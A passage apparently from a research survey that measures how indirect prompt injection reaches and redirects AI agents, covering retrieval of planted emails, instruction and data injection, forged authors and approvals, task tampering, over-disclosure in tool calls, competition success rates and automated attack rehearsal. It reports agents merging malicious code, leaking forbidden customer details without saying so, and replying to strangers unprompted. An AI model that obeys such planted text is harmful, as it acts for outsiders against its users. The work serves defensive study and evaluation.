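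That wording can still matter. The agents often replaced the user's question with a shorter search phrase, for example reducing a question about the number and types of deal discrepancies to three words. The tuned emails still reached the top five almost every time, but in one task with GPT-4o, emails that merely repeated the user's question reached it only 56% of the time.

The experiment also shows that r and c can't always be measured separately, because words added to get a text found can also change how the model treats it. Chang and colleagues compared the tuned emails with the same attack text placed straight into the context. A single agent using GPT-4o-mini ran the program in 4% of attempts with the placed text, but in 26% when a tuned email arrived through search. In another task, GPT-4o sent a phishing link in 77% of attempts with the placed text and 66% with the tuned email. With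 ten questions and five runs of each, some of this is chance.

### From a high ranking to a high chance of being read

A text that ranks highly for a question has no effect until somebody asks the question. For a searchable collection, r can be split as

r = d × a × k,

where d is the chance that the message gets past the filters and into the collection, a is the chance that someone asks a matching question while it is there, and k is the chance that it then ranks in the top K. The retrieval studies above measure k.

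Suppose, with invented numbers for the rest, that half of such messages get into the collection, that there is a 1% chance of a matching question on any day, and that k = 0.94, the average for ten-token triggers. For one day,

r = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.94 ≈ 0.005.

If the message stays for 90 days and the days are independent, a rises to 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.60, and r rises to about 0.28. How long a company keeps old messages in its assistant's search index may therefore matter as much as how well the attacker tunes the planted one.

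EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of this kind of waiting in a real product. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who cannot query Copilot and can only send an email to an employee. The email sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot about something related, and Copilot's ordinary search then brings it into the context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the flaw "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click on anything, although the attack still depends on the employee asking a suitable question.

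An attacker can raise the chance that a user's question matches the planted content by covering more subjects. According to SC Media, the security company that found the flaw said an attacker could send many emails on different topics, or one long email with sections on matters such as staff induction and leave. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The case shows that a commercial product's search could retrieve an outsider's email, but not how often this would happen.

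### Reading without a ranking

Some agents select content by when it arrives. If an assistant summarises the ten latest emails, whether it reads a particular message depends on timing, not on the message's subject. Suppose an employee's inbox receives 40 messages spread evenly over 24 hours. A stranger's message is then among the latest ten for about six hours. If the employee asks for one summary a day, at a time the stranger can't predict, the chance that the assistant reads the message is about 25%.

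In two of the four levels of a competition run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the simulated user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, and the organisers made sure the attacker's email was among them. In the other two levels, the assistant searched for the ten emails most relevant to a topic. Of about 371,000 submissions in the main phase, 362,000 reached the model, but fewer than 1% of all submissions completed the attack.

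Getting the agent to read the planted content was by far the easiest stage, but the conditions favoured the attackers. They knew the topic and how the search worked, and in half the levels the agent was certain to read the content. The roughly 9,000 cases where the agent didn't read it must all come from the two levels with a search, so the failure rate there was higher than the overall 2%.

A web page the user has opened needs no ranking either. If the user asks a browser assistant to summarise it, the assistant reads whatever part of the page its software passes on, including a stranger's comment. The low compliance rates that Khodayari and colleagues measured apply to this situation, but they don't measure how often an agent visits such a page.

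An agent that has to find its own way to a page may not reach it. *RedTeamCUA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, has a separate category for runs in which the agent fails to reach the planted text. Without that category, an agent that navigates badly would look secure. A more capable successor might reach the text more often and so face more attacks, even if it resists each one equally well.

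### Tasks that can be finished without reading

A benchmark can also understate the risk if its tasks give the agent no reason to read the attacker's text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports this flaw in WASP, a benchmark for web agents. One WASP task asks the agent to comment on a reported software problem, saying that the team is working on it. The attack is in the problem's description, which the agent doesn't need to read to post the comment.

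Nikolić and colleagues replaced this with a task that depends on the description, in which the agent had to post one comment if the description mentioned critical data loss and a different one if it did not. They also gave the planted reports more believable titles and strengthened the attacks. WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models, but the revised version succeeded in 17% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4 without a defence. Because they changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much of the 17% is due to the new task.

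Suppose an agent reads the description in one run out of five and follows the planted text in 15% of those runs. The attack's success rate on the benchmark would be 3%. That figure is right for users who only ask for a fixed comment, but for users whose requests depend on the description, the risk would be 15%, five times as high. The support assistant is like the second case because it can't answer a warranty question without reading the email.

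On a web page, the boundary between r and c is less clear than this calculation suggests. The description may be on the screen, and so in the agent's context, while the agent looks only for the comment box. A low success rate could then mean that the text never entered the context, that the model did not need it for its task, or that the model recognised the attack and refused. Only the last is resistance, and the success rate alone cannot distinguish it from the other two.

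Auditors sometimes force the agent to read the suspect source. *PI-Hunter* (2026), a tool for finding hidden injections, rewrites a user's request so that the agent must examine that source, for example by presenting the user as a new employee who needs all the background it contains. This is a sensible way to expose planted text, but ordinary users may seldom make such thorough requests. A success rate measured this way therefore estimates c for an agent that has been made to read the source carefully.

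## How planted content changes what an agent does

Once the stranger's message is in the support assistant's context, the risk depends on c, the chance that the message changes the assistant's behaviour as the stranger intended. The message can try to replace the employee's task, or it can leave the task alone and change something the task depends on, such as a sender's name or a refund rule. The second approach is usually harder to notice because the assistant still does what the employee asked.

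### Instruction injection

In instruction injection, the model takes planted data for a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, expresses this by comparing two inputs to the same model:

LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, (T, U)).

I stands for the instructions from the developer and the user. T is trusted data, which the tools or the agent's own software generate, such as an email's sender field. U is untrusted data, such as the email's body, and A is the attacker's text. ‖ means that A is embedded in the item before it, and ≈ means that the outputs are almost the same. The attack works when A is in the body of an email but the model behaves as if the user or developer had written it. For example, the support assistant might drop the warranty question and follow an instruction in a stranger's email to forward a contract.

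Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can override its role marker, and they tested what makes this more likely. They wrote 212 framings of the same command to send out a file. Only 24% of the framings simply claimed to come from the user, but these made up all of the 5% that the model represented most strongly as user text. In another test, they took a command on a web page and added fake reasoning that imitated the model's own private reasoning. Compliance rose from at most 26% with the plain command to between 56% and 70% for every model.

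The quality of the fake argument hardly mattered. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style reduced success from 61% to 10%. The models date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

A model's internal state may also distinguish a command that is only data from one it should carry out, yet the model may still act on the data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave small open models the same command either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. A simple classifier could tell the two cases apart from the models' internal states, with an AUC of about 0.92 even when formatting gave no clue. In one model, the researchers then took pairs of prompts and swapped the part of the internal state that carried this distinction.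 This changed the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases when done in later layers, but never in earlier layers, where the distinction was already readable. The result is consistent with the finding about style, because the user's own words in these prompts said what to do with the command. It suggests that teaching a model to recognise planted commands may not be enough to stop it following them.

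### Commands that stay close to the task

A planted command can be related to the user's task. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested commands whose outcome resembles a correct answer. In one example, a user wants an announcement written from notes about a workshop at 10 a.m., and the planted command is to write 11 a.m. instead. Other commands were designed to produce harmful results, such as an otherwise accurate announcement that includes the organiser's private phone number.

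The table gives results for five of the seven models on tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Each figure is the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The fixed commands come from an earlier benchmark and are requests for things like an advertisement or a link to a fake login page.

| Model | Fixed commands | Near-correct but wrong answer | Near-correct but harmful answer |
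|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Meta-SecAlign's developers trained it to resist prompt injection, but it did worse on wrong answers than three of the general models in the table. On two benchmarks for agents with tools, commands to do the task slightly wrong succeeded 7.5% to 43.4% of the time, compared with 0% to 6.3% for the fixed commands. The agent figures are less comparable because the researchers checked the agent's tool calls in one case and the resulting state of the environment in the other.

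Closeness to the task is probably only part of the explanation. Requests for fake login pages resemble attacks that developers already train against, while a changed starting time does not. Harmful answers were also harder for every model to be made to give than merely wrong ones, which suggests that models respond to signs of harm as well as to irrelevance.

The experiment also gave the attacker a lot of help. The model that wrote the commands received the user's request, the surrounding document, an accepted answer and, for agents, descriptions of the tools. The stranger writing to the support inbox would have to guess most of this, though the questions customers send are a fair guide to what the assistant has to answer.

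### Data injection

Data injection contains no command that the model must obey. The model takes the attacker's text for a trusted fact and carries on with the user's task. In the same notation,

LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ‖ A, U)).

The input is the same as before, but the model now treats A as part of the trusted data T instead of the instructions I.

The attack depends on how tools pass data to a model. An email tool may return each message as a record with named fields for the sender, subject and body. Delimiters, such as quotation marks, braces and colons, separate the fields. If the body contains a quotation mark, the tool can put a backslash before it to show that it is ordinary text.

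A parser, the part of a conventional program that reads such records, follows this rule every time, so an attacker can fool it only by placing exactly the right characters where the program fails to neutralise them. A model has no fixed rule for where a field ends. It infers what the text most probably represents, so it can mistake a passage laid out like a record for a real one, even if a parser would reject the punctuation. In the punctuation tests by Choi and colleagues, even dollar signs could stand in for quotation marks.

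Suppose an employee tells the support assistant to send customers any documents that the warranty manager has approved for them. A stranger emails to ask for an internal repair manual. Further down, the email contains text made to look like a separate message in which the warranty manager, whose name is on the company's website, approves the request.

| | What the email tool returned | What the model may perceive |
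|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | One | Two |
| Senders | The stranger | The stranger and the warranty manager |
| Approval | Part of the stranger's text | A message from the warranty manager |

If the model reads the email as two messages, the assistant sends the manual, following the employee's instruction as it understood it. A check for forged addresses wouldn't catch the email, because the stranger sent it from their own address and the false sender appears only in the body.

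Choi and colleagues measured how often models make this basic mistake, using 157 test cases in which a model read a tool's output and answered a question such as who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's value. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the success rate ranged from 33.3% to 100% for web-page data, compared with 31.3% to 43.3% for complete JSON records. The web agents they examined don't escape the markers that separate page elements, so an attacker can insert real markers, which may partly explain the higher rates.

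They then ran complete agents using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Without added defences, data injection succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks, while the benchmark's 935 instruction injections succeeded in 0.2%. With current agent defences, instruction injection succeeded in 0% to 0.7% of attacks, but data injection still succeeded in up to 50%. One input filter flagged 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. Only one configuration, which strictly tracked where every value came from, stopped all the data injections. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

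The gap in success rates probably overstates how much more dangerous data injections are than instruction injections. AgentDojo's instruction injections have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against them, whereas the data injections were new. Instruction injections that people wrote for the LLMail-Inject competition worked far more often against GPT-5 than AgentDojo's did against GPT-5.2. The low rates for AgentDojo's injections therefore show that these defences handle familiar commands well, but other planted commands can still work.

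### Browser and coding agents

Choi and colleagues also attacked commercial and open-source agents, using only text that a member of the public could post.

| Agents | What the attacker forged | What the agent then tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | The number that identifies a button, in a product review | Click "Buy Now" while trying to open more of a review |
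| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | The author of a comment on a code issue | Install the attacker's package as a maintainer's suggested fix |
| Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | A record of a code check that never took place | Merge a malicious change after "reviewing" a harmless one |

In the browser case, the user asked for a summary of the reviews on a page. These agents number the elements of a page in order, so the attacker could work out the purchase button's number in advance. The agent's software kept an accurate list of buttons throughout, and clicked the button whose number the model gave it.

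Several of these attacks still needed the user's approval. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but its request didn't identify the button or give a reason. The three coding agents asked by default before running a command or merging a change. Claude Code's request described the package as one a maintainer had suggested, because the model had already taken the forged author to be real. Choi and colleagues argue that users would probably approve such requests. They showed that agents can produce misleading requests, but didn't measure how many people approve them. In the formula for p, approval affects e, the chance that the changed behaviour does harm. An approval request helps only if it includes information the attacker couldn't falsify.

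The email demonstrations were more modest. When connected to an inbox, ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong sender after the user asked who had written a message. Another attack forged an administrator's message in the workplace chat service Slack, but the attacker was an ordinary member of the workspace. Companies grant that access, so the Slack case is weaker evidence of what outsiders can do.

The Hacker News, citing Choi, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack as valid. It also reported that the researchers had not heard of any released or planned fix. Nanobrowser had not replied when the researchers published in July 2026. The report found no public evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

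### Task tampering

An attacker can also influence a task without forging a trusted field, by making a false claim as themselves about something they have no authority to decide. Zhang and colleagues call the result task tampering. In their refund dispute example, the agent has to issue a refund either way, and the buyer's false evidence changes only the amount.

Their benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, a bot that maintains a code project, and an agent that settles marketplace disputes. In each case, the user's request determines the right decision or names the record or procedure that does. The researchers kept the task and the harmful outcome the same and varied which part of the agent's decision the planted text tried to falsify. The table gives average success rates for five models, without a defence and with one that detects and removes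 suspicious text.

| What the text targets | In the refund case | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | Tells the agent to pay the higher amount | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Says policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | Says a smaller refund will lead the buyer to reverse the payment | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | Says the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
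| The meaning of a record | Says the recorded amount leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | Says the authorised amount is the higher one | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Direct instructions ranked in the middle for effectiveness without a defence and last with one. For the two models that the researchers examined closely, the filter fully removed about four in five direct instructions, but only about a third or fewer of the claims about records and the current state, which look like ordinary evidence in a dispute. A different defence, which restricts the tools and arguments an agent may use, reduced the overall attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. It rarely blocked an attack, because the agent needed the refund tool anyway and took the amount from material it read during the task.

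The overall rate without a defence ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1, and newer models may do better. But resistance is easier in the benchmark than it often is in practice, because the user has already specified what the decision should be based on. An employee who just writes "sort out this refund" gives the assistant less guidance.

Of the 90 cases, 62 fit an outside attacker, who is either a contributor to an open-source project or a buyer or seller in a marketplace. The other 28 involve vendors, partners and clients who share a workspace with the company. The averages in the table cover both groups.

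### False authority without a record to check

For some claims, no record exists that an agent could check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that an attacker can always supply a false statement that would make an action appropriate if it were true, and that a defender who rejects all such statements will also reject true ones.

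The argument is persuasive when the agent has to decide from the email alone, but much less so when the agent can look up the approval in a system the sender can't edit, as in Zhang and colleagues' cases. The argument also doesn't show how often such claims work.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause: one version claimed that the assistant was authorised to act, and the other did not. Two widely used injection detectors could barely distinguish the versions, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. But the false claim made little difference to what the agent did. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and to 49.8% of the neutral ones. The larger problem in this test was that the model often replied to strangers without permission, whether or not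 the email claimed authority.

### Over-disclosure through tool calls

Planted content can also persuade an agent to include information that it has for a legitimate reason but should have kept back, while leaving the task and its result correct. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied this by asking models to prepare a product offer with a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation in the context. A benchmark rule prohibited sending these details, but a memo under the attacker's control stated, with increasing insistence, that the review process required them.

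The researchers tested every combination of six levels of pressure and four levels of privacy instruction once on each of five models, for 120 sessions. They counted a session as a leak if the model's tool call contained at least one prohibited detail.

| Privacy instruction | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None visible to the model | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
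| The same, with explicit priority over memos and claims of authority | 8 of 30 |

The share of sessions with a leak ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those sessions leaked 3.25 of the four details on average. Haiku's rate may be too low, because 10 of its 24 responses contained no tool call that the researchers could read and were counted as sessions without a leak. The strictest instruction stopped every leak from the two DeepSeek models, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. The DeepSeek models never described their disclosures as exceptions to the rule, so a user who saw only a model's written explanation could easily miss the leak.

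These results show that models will write such calls, but not how much the attacker's memo contributes. The published leak rates combine all the levels of pressure, including the lowest, which had no memo, only empty fields for the prohibited details. The customer data was invented, every session used the same task, and the researchers captured the calls without sending them anywhere.

An attacker might write to the support inbox claiming that consumer law requires any answer about a fault to include the technician's internal notes. The assistant would reply to the attacker anyway, so the attacker wouldn't need to redirect the message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report a related weakness that appears without deliberate manipulation. When one message contained several requests, permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases.

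### What the attacker has to know

None of these attacks needs access to the model's weights or the company's systems, but they call for different knowledge.

| Mechanism | What the attacker needs to know | What the attacker can leave to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction injection, unrelated command | That an agent with a useful tool may read the text | Finding the data and operating the tool |
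| Instruction injection, close to the task | The likely request and roughly what a correct answer looks like | The rest of the answer |
| Data injection | The data format, and a name or identifier that the agent will trust | The whole of the user's task |
| Task tampering | Which decisions the attacker's text will inform | The exact request and the choice of tool |
| Over-disclosure | The general purpose of the work and which details a reply or tool call has room for | The private details themselves |

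An outsider can often recover the data format from a copy of the product, and a maintainer's name is usually public. A buyer in a dispute already knows that the agent will decide on a refund. Task tampering may be the easiest of the more discreet attacks for an outsider to prepare, because it requires neither the format nor the user's exact words. *ARGUS* (2026) assumes the attacker knows more. In its definition of "context-aware" injection, the attacker writes text for the current task and targets the decision that the surrounding material is meant to support. A success rate measured with such text would apply to an outsider only if the task is predictable.

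An attack that stays close to the agent's task usually gains the attacker less than one that departs from it. A buyer who tampers with a refund can change the amount but can't obtain the company's contracts, because the task doesn't involve them. An attacker who plants a command can ask for anything the agent's tools can reach. An outsider who wants something unrelated to the task may therefore have to plant a command, which is the kind of attack that current models and filters recognise best.

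## What published attack success rates assume

Published success rates for planted commands vary widely, even for a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 has at least four. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports three from a public competition, and The Decoder reports a fourth.

| What the researchers counted | Rate for Claude Opus 4.5 |
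|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Replays of competition attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Single tries with "very strong" attacks in a separate benchmark | 4.7% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone ever succeeded | 35.1% |

The rates differ because the researchers chose different attacks, allowed different numbers of tries, and counted either attempts or scenarios. A reader can't judge what a rate means for a stranger writing to the support inbox without knowing what the attacker in the test was given.

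### The public competition

The security firm Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents and eight involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. The published rates leave out four scenarios from an opening round.

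Each scenario started partway through a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The entrant filled a gap in one piece of outside data, and the agent continued from there. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check urgent emails, and the entrant controlled part of a marketing email in the inbox. The entrant's goal was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

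In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it caused the harmful action and kept it hidden from the user. A program checked the agent's actions, and a second judge scored its final reply for signs of the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-using agents, 3.1% against computer-operating agents and 2.5% against coding agents.

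These percentages are shares of all attempts. Entrants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about 68,000 attempts, so the overall success rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The 3.2% figure counts all the failures from experimenting. The 12.8% figure is more relevant to an attacker who practises privately and sends only what seems to work, although the entrants practised on the target itself.

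Differing denominators also make it hard to measure progress between competitions. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, in spring 2025, with 1.8 million attacks and more than 62,000 successes. About 3.4% of attacks therefore succeeded, yet the article gives an average success rate of 12.7%, and 27.1% for indirect attacks. The higher figures presumably use a smaller denominator. Comparing 27.1% with the later competition's 3.2% would suggest far more improvement than the evidence supports.

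### What entrants could see

The entrants knew much more about the agent's situation than an outsider normally would.

| What entrants had | What an outsider could use instead |
|---|---|
| The conversation up to the point of attack | A guess at what the user is likely to ask |
| The exact harmful action, including the tool call and its arguments | The tool's name from a copy of the product, but no private details |
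| A view of the tools the agent had used so far, without their full definitions | A copy of the product or its documentation |
| The agent's response to every attempt | Responses from a copy, and perhaps a reply from the target |

Dziemian and colleagues state that real attackers have a limited view of an agent's conversation and tools, and would need separate reconnaissance to learn details such as email identifiers and tool names. In the contract-deadline scenario, an attacker with a copy of the assistant could learn which tool marks a message as read, but not the message's identifier or even that there is a contract.

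The entrants also didn't have to get the agent to read their text, because every scenario placed it in the agent's context. This sets r = 1 in the formula for p.

An early test suggests that wrong information about a target can hurt an attacker more than correct information helps. In 2024, AgentDojo varied whether a planted command addressed the user and the model by name. The correct names raised the success rate only slightly, but wrong names lowered it considerably. The models tested are now old, and knowing a name is a much smaller advantage than seeing the whole conversation, so the test is little help in estimating how much the competition's entrants gained from their view.

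White-box studies such as *AgentXploit* assume still more, so a success rate from one would describe what a developer's own review can find.

### Why the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because of the help the entrants received. An attacker with less information would probably succeed less often with the same effort. Some attackers could still exceed these rates, however, because effort varied among entrants and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results.

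The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the rates. About 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the agent's reply, which gives the reported 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attempts that produced the action passed the reply check, so its reported 0.5% means that about 2% of attempts produced the action. The higher figures are the relevant ones for an attacker who wants a file sent out immediately and doesn't care whether the user finds out a minute later.

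The organisers also turned off extended reasoning on most models to make the comparison fairer. Reasoning may help a model resist. In a later replay of successful attacks, 30% worked against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. This result covers only one model, so it doesn't show how much the other models' rates would have changed.

"Single-turn" means that the entrant planted one text and the agent then worked through one turn, which could include several rounds of tool calls. The entrant could not follow up on what the agent did. Single-turn tests therefore leave out a stranger who uses a harmless answer from the support assistant to write a more convincing second email, as well as planted text that has no effect until a later conversation.

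Continuing the conversation can change an attack's success rate considerably. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% for single prompts to 24.7% over several turns, and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.6% to 16.2%. The rate fell for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it went from 64.9% to 30.9%. The attacker in these tests appears to have typed prompts directly to the model, as a user would. A stranger who relies on email needs the assistant to read every message and send something useful back, so their success rate could increase much less.

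### Feedback and repeated tries

Successful attacks on each model in the competition accumulated at a roughly constant rate over thousands of attempts. Entrants did not run out of ways to break even the most resistant models. For some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because entrants were reusing a method that had worked.

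A steady overall rate can hide large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, entrants would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%. Uneven effort explains some of the difference, but the successes were probably also concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak. An attacker's chance of success against a single target therefore depends heavily on whether that target resembles one of the weak scenarios.

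Feedback from the target is most useful while an attacker is developing a text. Once the text works, someone else can use it without feedback. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by replaying 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The pool included attacks that had originally broken the model under test, so the figures slightly overstate how well attacks transfer between models.

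The 44 replayed attacks that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models in 44% to 81% of cases, while none of the attacks developed on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. An outsider who practises on a freely downloadable model may therefore learn little about how to attack a well-defended commercial one, but practising on the commercial model can produce attacks that work on many others.

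Attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model did not always work again on that same model, though they succeeded in at least half of replays. An outside attacker whose message worked once on a purchased copy should not expect it to work every time on the company's assistant, even if the two are identical.

One entrant wrote a family of 63 attacks that presented the situation to the model as a simulation with special controls. With only small changes, the text worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This weakens the objection that competition results depend on every attacker having the entrants' view of the target, because an attacker without that view could reuse a text written by someone who had it. The attacker would still need to add the right harmful action for the new target.

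A live test by email came closer to an outsider's position. Willison (2026) describes people emailing an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to try to trick it into leaking a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. The volume of incoming mail also led Google to suspend the account, which shows that repeated attempts can attract attention.

If the 6,000 emails had been independent attempts with equal chances of success, the result would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. The chances were surely not equal, and a few skilled attackers might have done better than the average sender. The agent's standing instructions also prohibited revealing credentials or running commands on the basis of an email. A support assistant without such rules, or one faced with a false claim about a refund, could behave quite differently.

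### An attacker who can only post

The competition limited where entrants could write but gave them a detailed view of the target. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker less freedom to write and less information about the target. The benchmark uses working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, where the attacker can open an issue, write a post or add a comment, but cannot change the page's layout, create pop-ups or edit what others have written.

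They chose these limits because earlier tests had often let the attacker control the whole page. They point out that someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from human customers and doesn't need to hijack an agent. They also objected to tests in which the agent only had to print a harmless phrase. Their 21 attacker goals include deleting a project, giving the attacker owner's rights to one and changing the email address of the user's account.

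The attacker knows little about the agent. In one version of the test, the planted text mentions the user's task, and in a weaker version it refers only to "your task". Both versions use fixed, handwritten templates, so the attacker does not learn from failures. However, the test sends the agent straight to the page that contains the attack.

Evtimov and colleagues found that agents started to follow the planted text in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had the highest rate on both measures and completed about one in five of the attacks it started. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started in 50% of cases and finished in 3.6%, so it completed about one in 14 of those it started.

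Both measures are useful. The first measures how often planted text diverts the agent, which can leave the user's task unfinished even if the attack goes no further. The second is closer to the attacker's chance of getting what they want. Reporting only the first would overstate the chance of a stolen project many times over. But a low second figure is weak evidence of safety, since it depends partly on how badly the agent uses a website.

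Nikolić and colleagues found that some WASP tasks can be completed without reading the attacker's text, so both measures may be too low for tasks that require reading it.

### Rehearsing on a local copy

WASP's fixed templates leave open how well the same kind of attacker might do with preparation. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, built a system that prepares attacks automatically. The attacker first studies a local copy of the agent, then attacks the real one through comments, messages, form fields or a website of their own. The preparation has three stages:

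1. The system runs the agent on an ordinary task and records what it does, including its exchanges with the model. It ranks the parts of each page by how much they influence the agent and how easily an attacker could use them.
2. It writes a planted text for the highest-ranked place, taking into account how the agent reasoned when it reached that place.
3. It runs the whole task again with the text in position. If the attack fails, it examines the record and changes the text or the place.

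On the goals the two studies share, MUZZLE succeeded end to end in 86.7% of cases, compared with 20% for WASP's templates. This suggests that weak attacks explain much of WASP's low completion rates. The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because MUZZLE also chooses where to place its text and tailors that text to the task.

The system found 44 attacks on four web applications, using ten attacker goals. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another, so a test confined to a single site could not have found them.

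Whether this attacker counts as an outsider depends on how the victim's agent runs. During rehearsal, the attacker intercepts the traffic between the agent and its model. Syros and colleagues argue that this works for proprietary agents as well as open-source ones, because the attacker can watch the requests leaving the attacker's own computer. But some agents run entirely on the vendor's servers, where customers never see that traffic. The attacker could still observe which pages the agent visits and what it does there, but would have to refine the text with less information.

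The rehearsal also uses a particular user task, so the results apply best to agents whose users make predictable requests.

### Agents that can finish the attacker's task

Evtimov and colleagues warn that more capable agents could be more vulnerable unless developers also improve their defences. An attacker's goal on a website often takes several steps, such as opening the project's settings, finding the right form, entering a name and saving the change. If the agent makes a mistake at any step, the attack can fail even though the agent was trying to carry it out.

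In an invented example, an attacker's goal takes six steps and a diverted agent completes each one 75% of the time, so it reaches the goal in 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of cases. If a better model completes each step 95% of the time, it reaches the goal in about 74% of cases. This modest improvement in ordinary competence roughly quadruples the attacker's success rate, even though the planted text diverts the agent no more often.

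Newer models may also be harder to divert. If better training cut the diversion rate from 86% to 5%, the more competent agent would complete the attacker's goal in about 3.7% of cases, compared with about 15% for the older one. The user would be safer even though the gap between how often the agent starts the attacker's task and how often it finishes would have almost closed.

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that the competition's models tended to have lower attack success rates if they scored higher on a test of difficult science questions, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist attacks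 better. The developer's training methods probably matter more than general ability.

### Success rates in system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Several recent cards use a Gray Swan benchmark that replays successful attacks from its competitions. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. Published results include Anthropic's from July 2026, quoted in Schneier on Security; OpenAI's from September, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); and Gray Swan's own from December, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

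| Model | Source | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | Schneier on Security | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schneier on Security | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | iAfrica | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | iAfrica | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | iAfrica | 94.3% |

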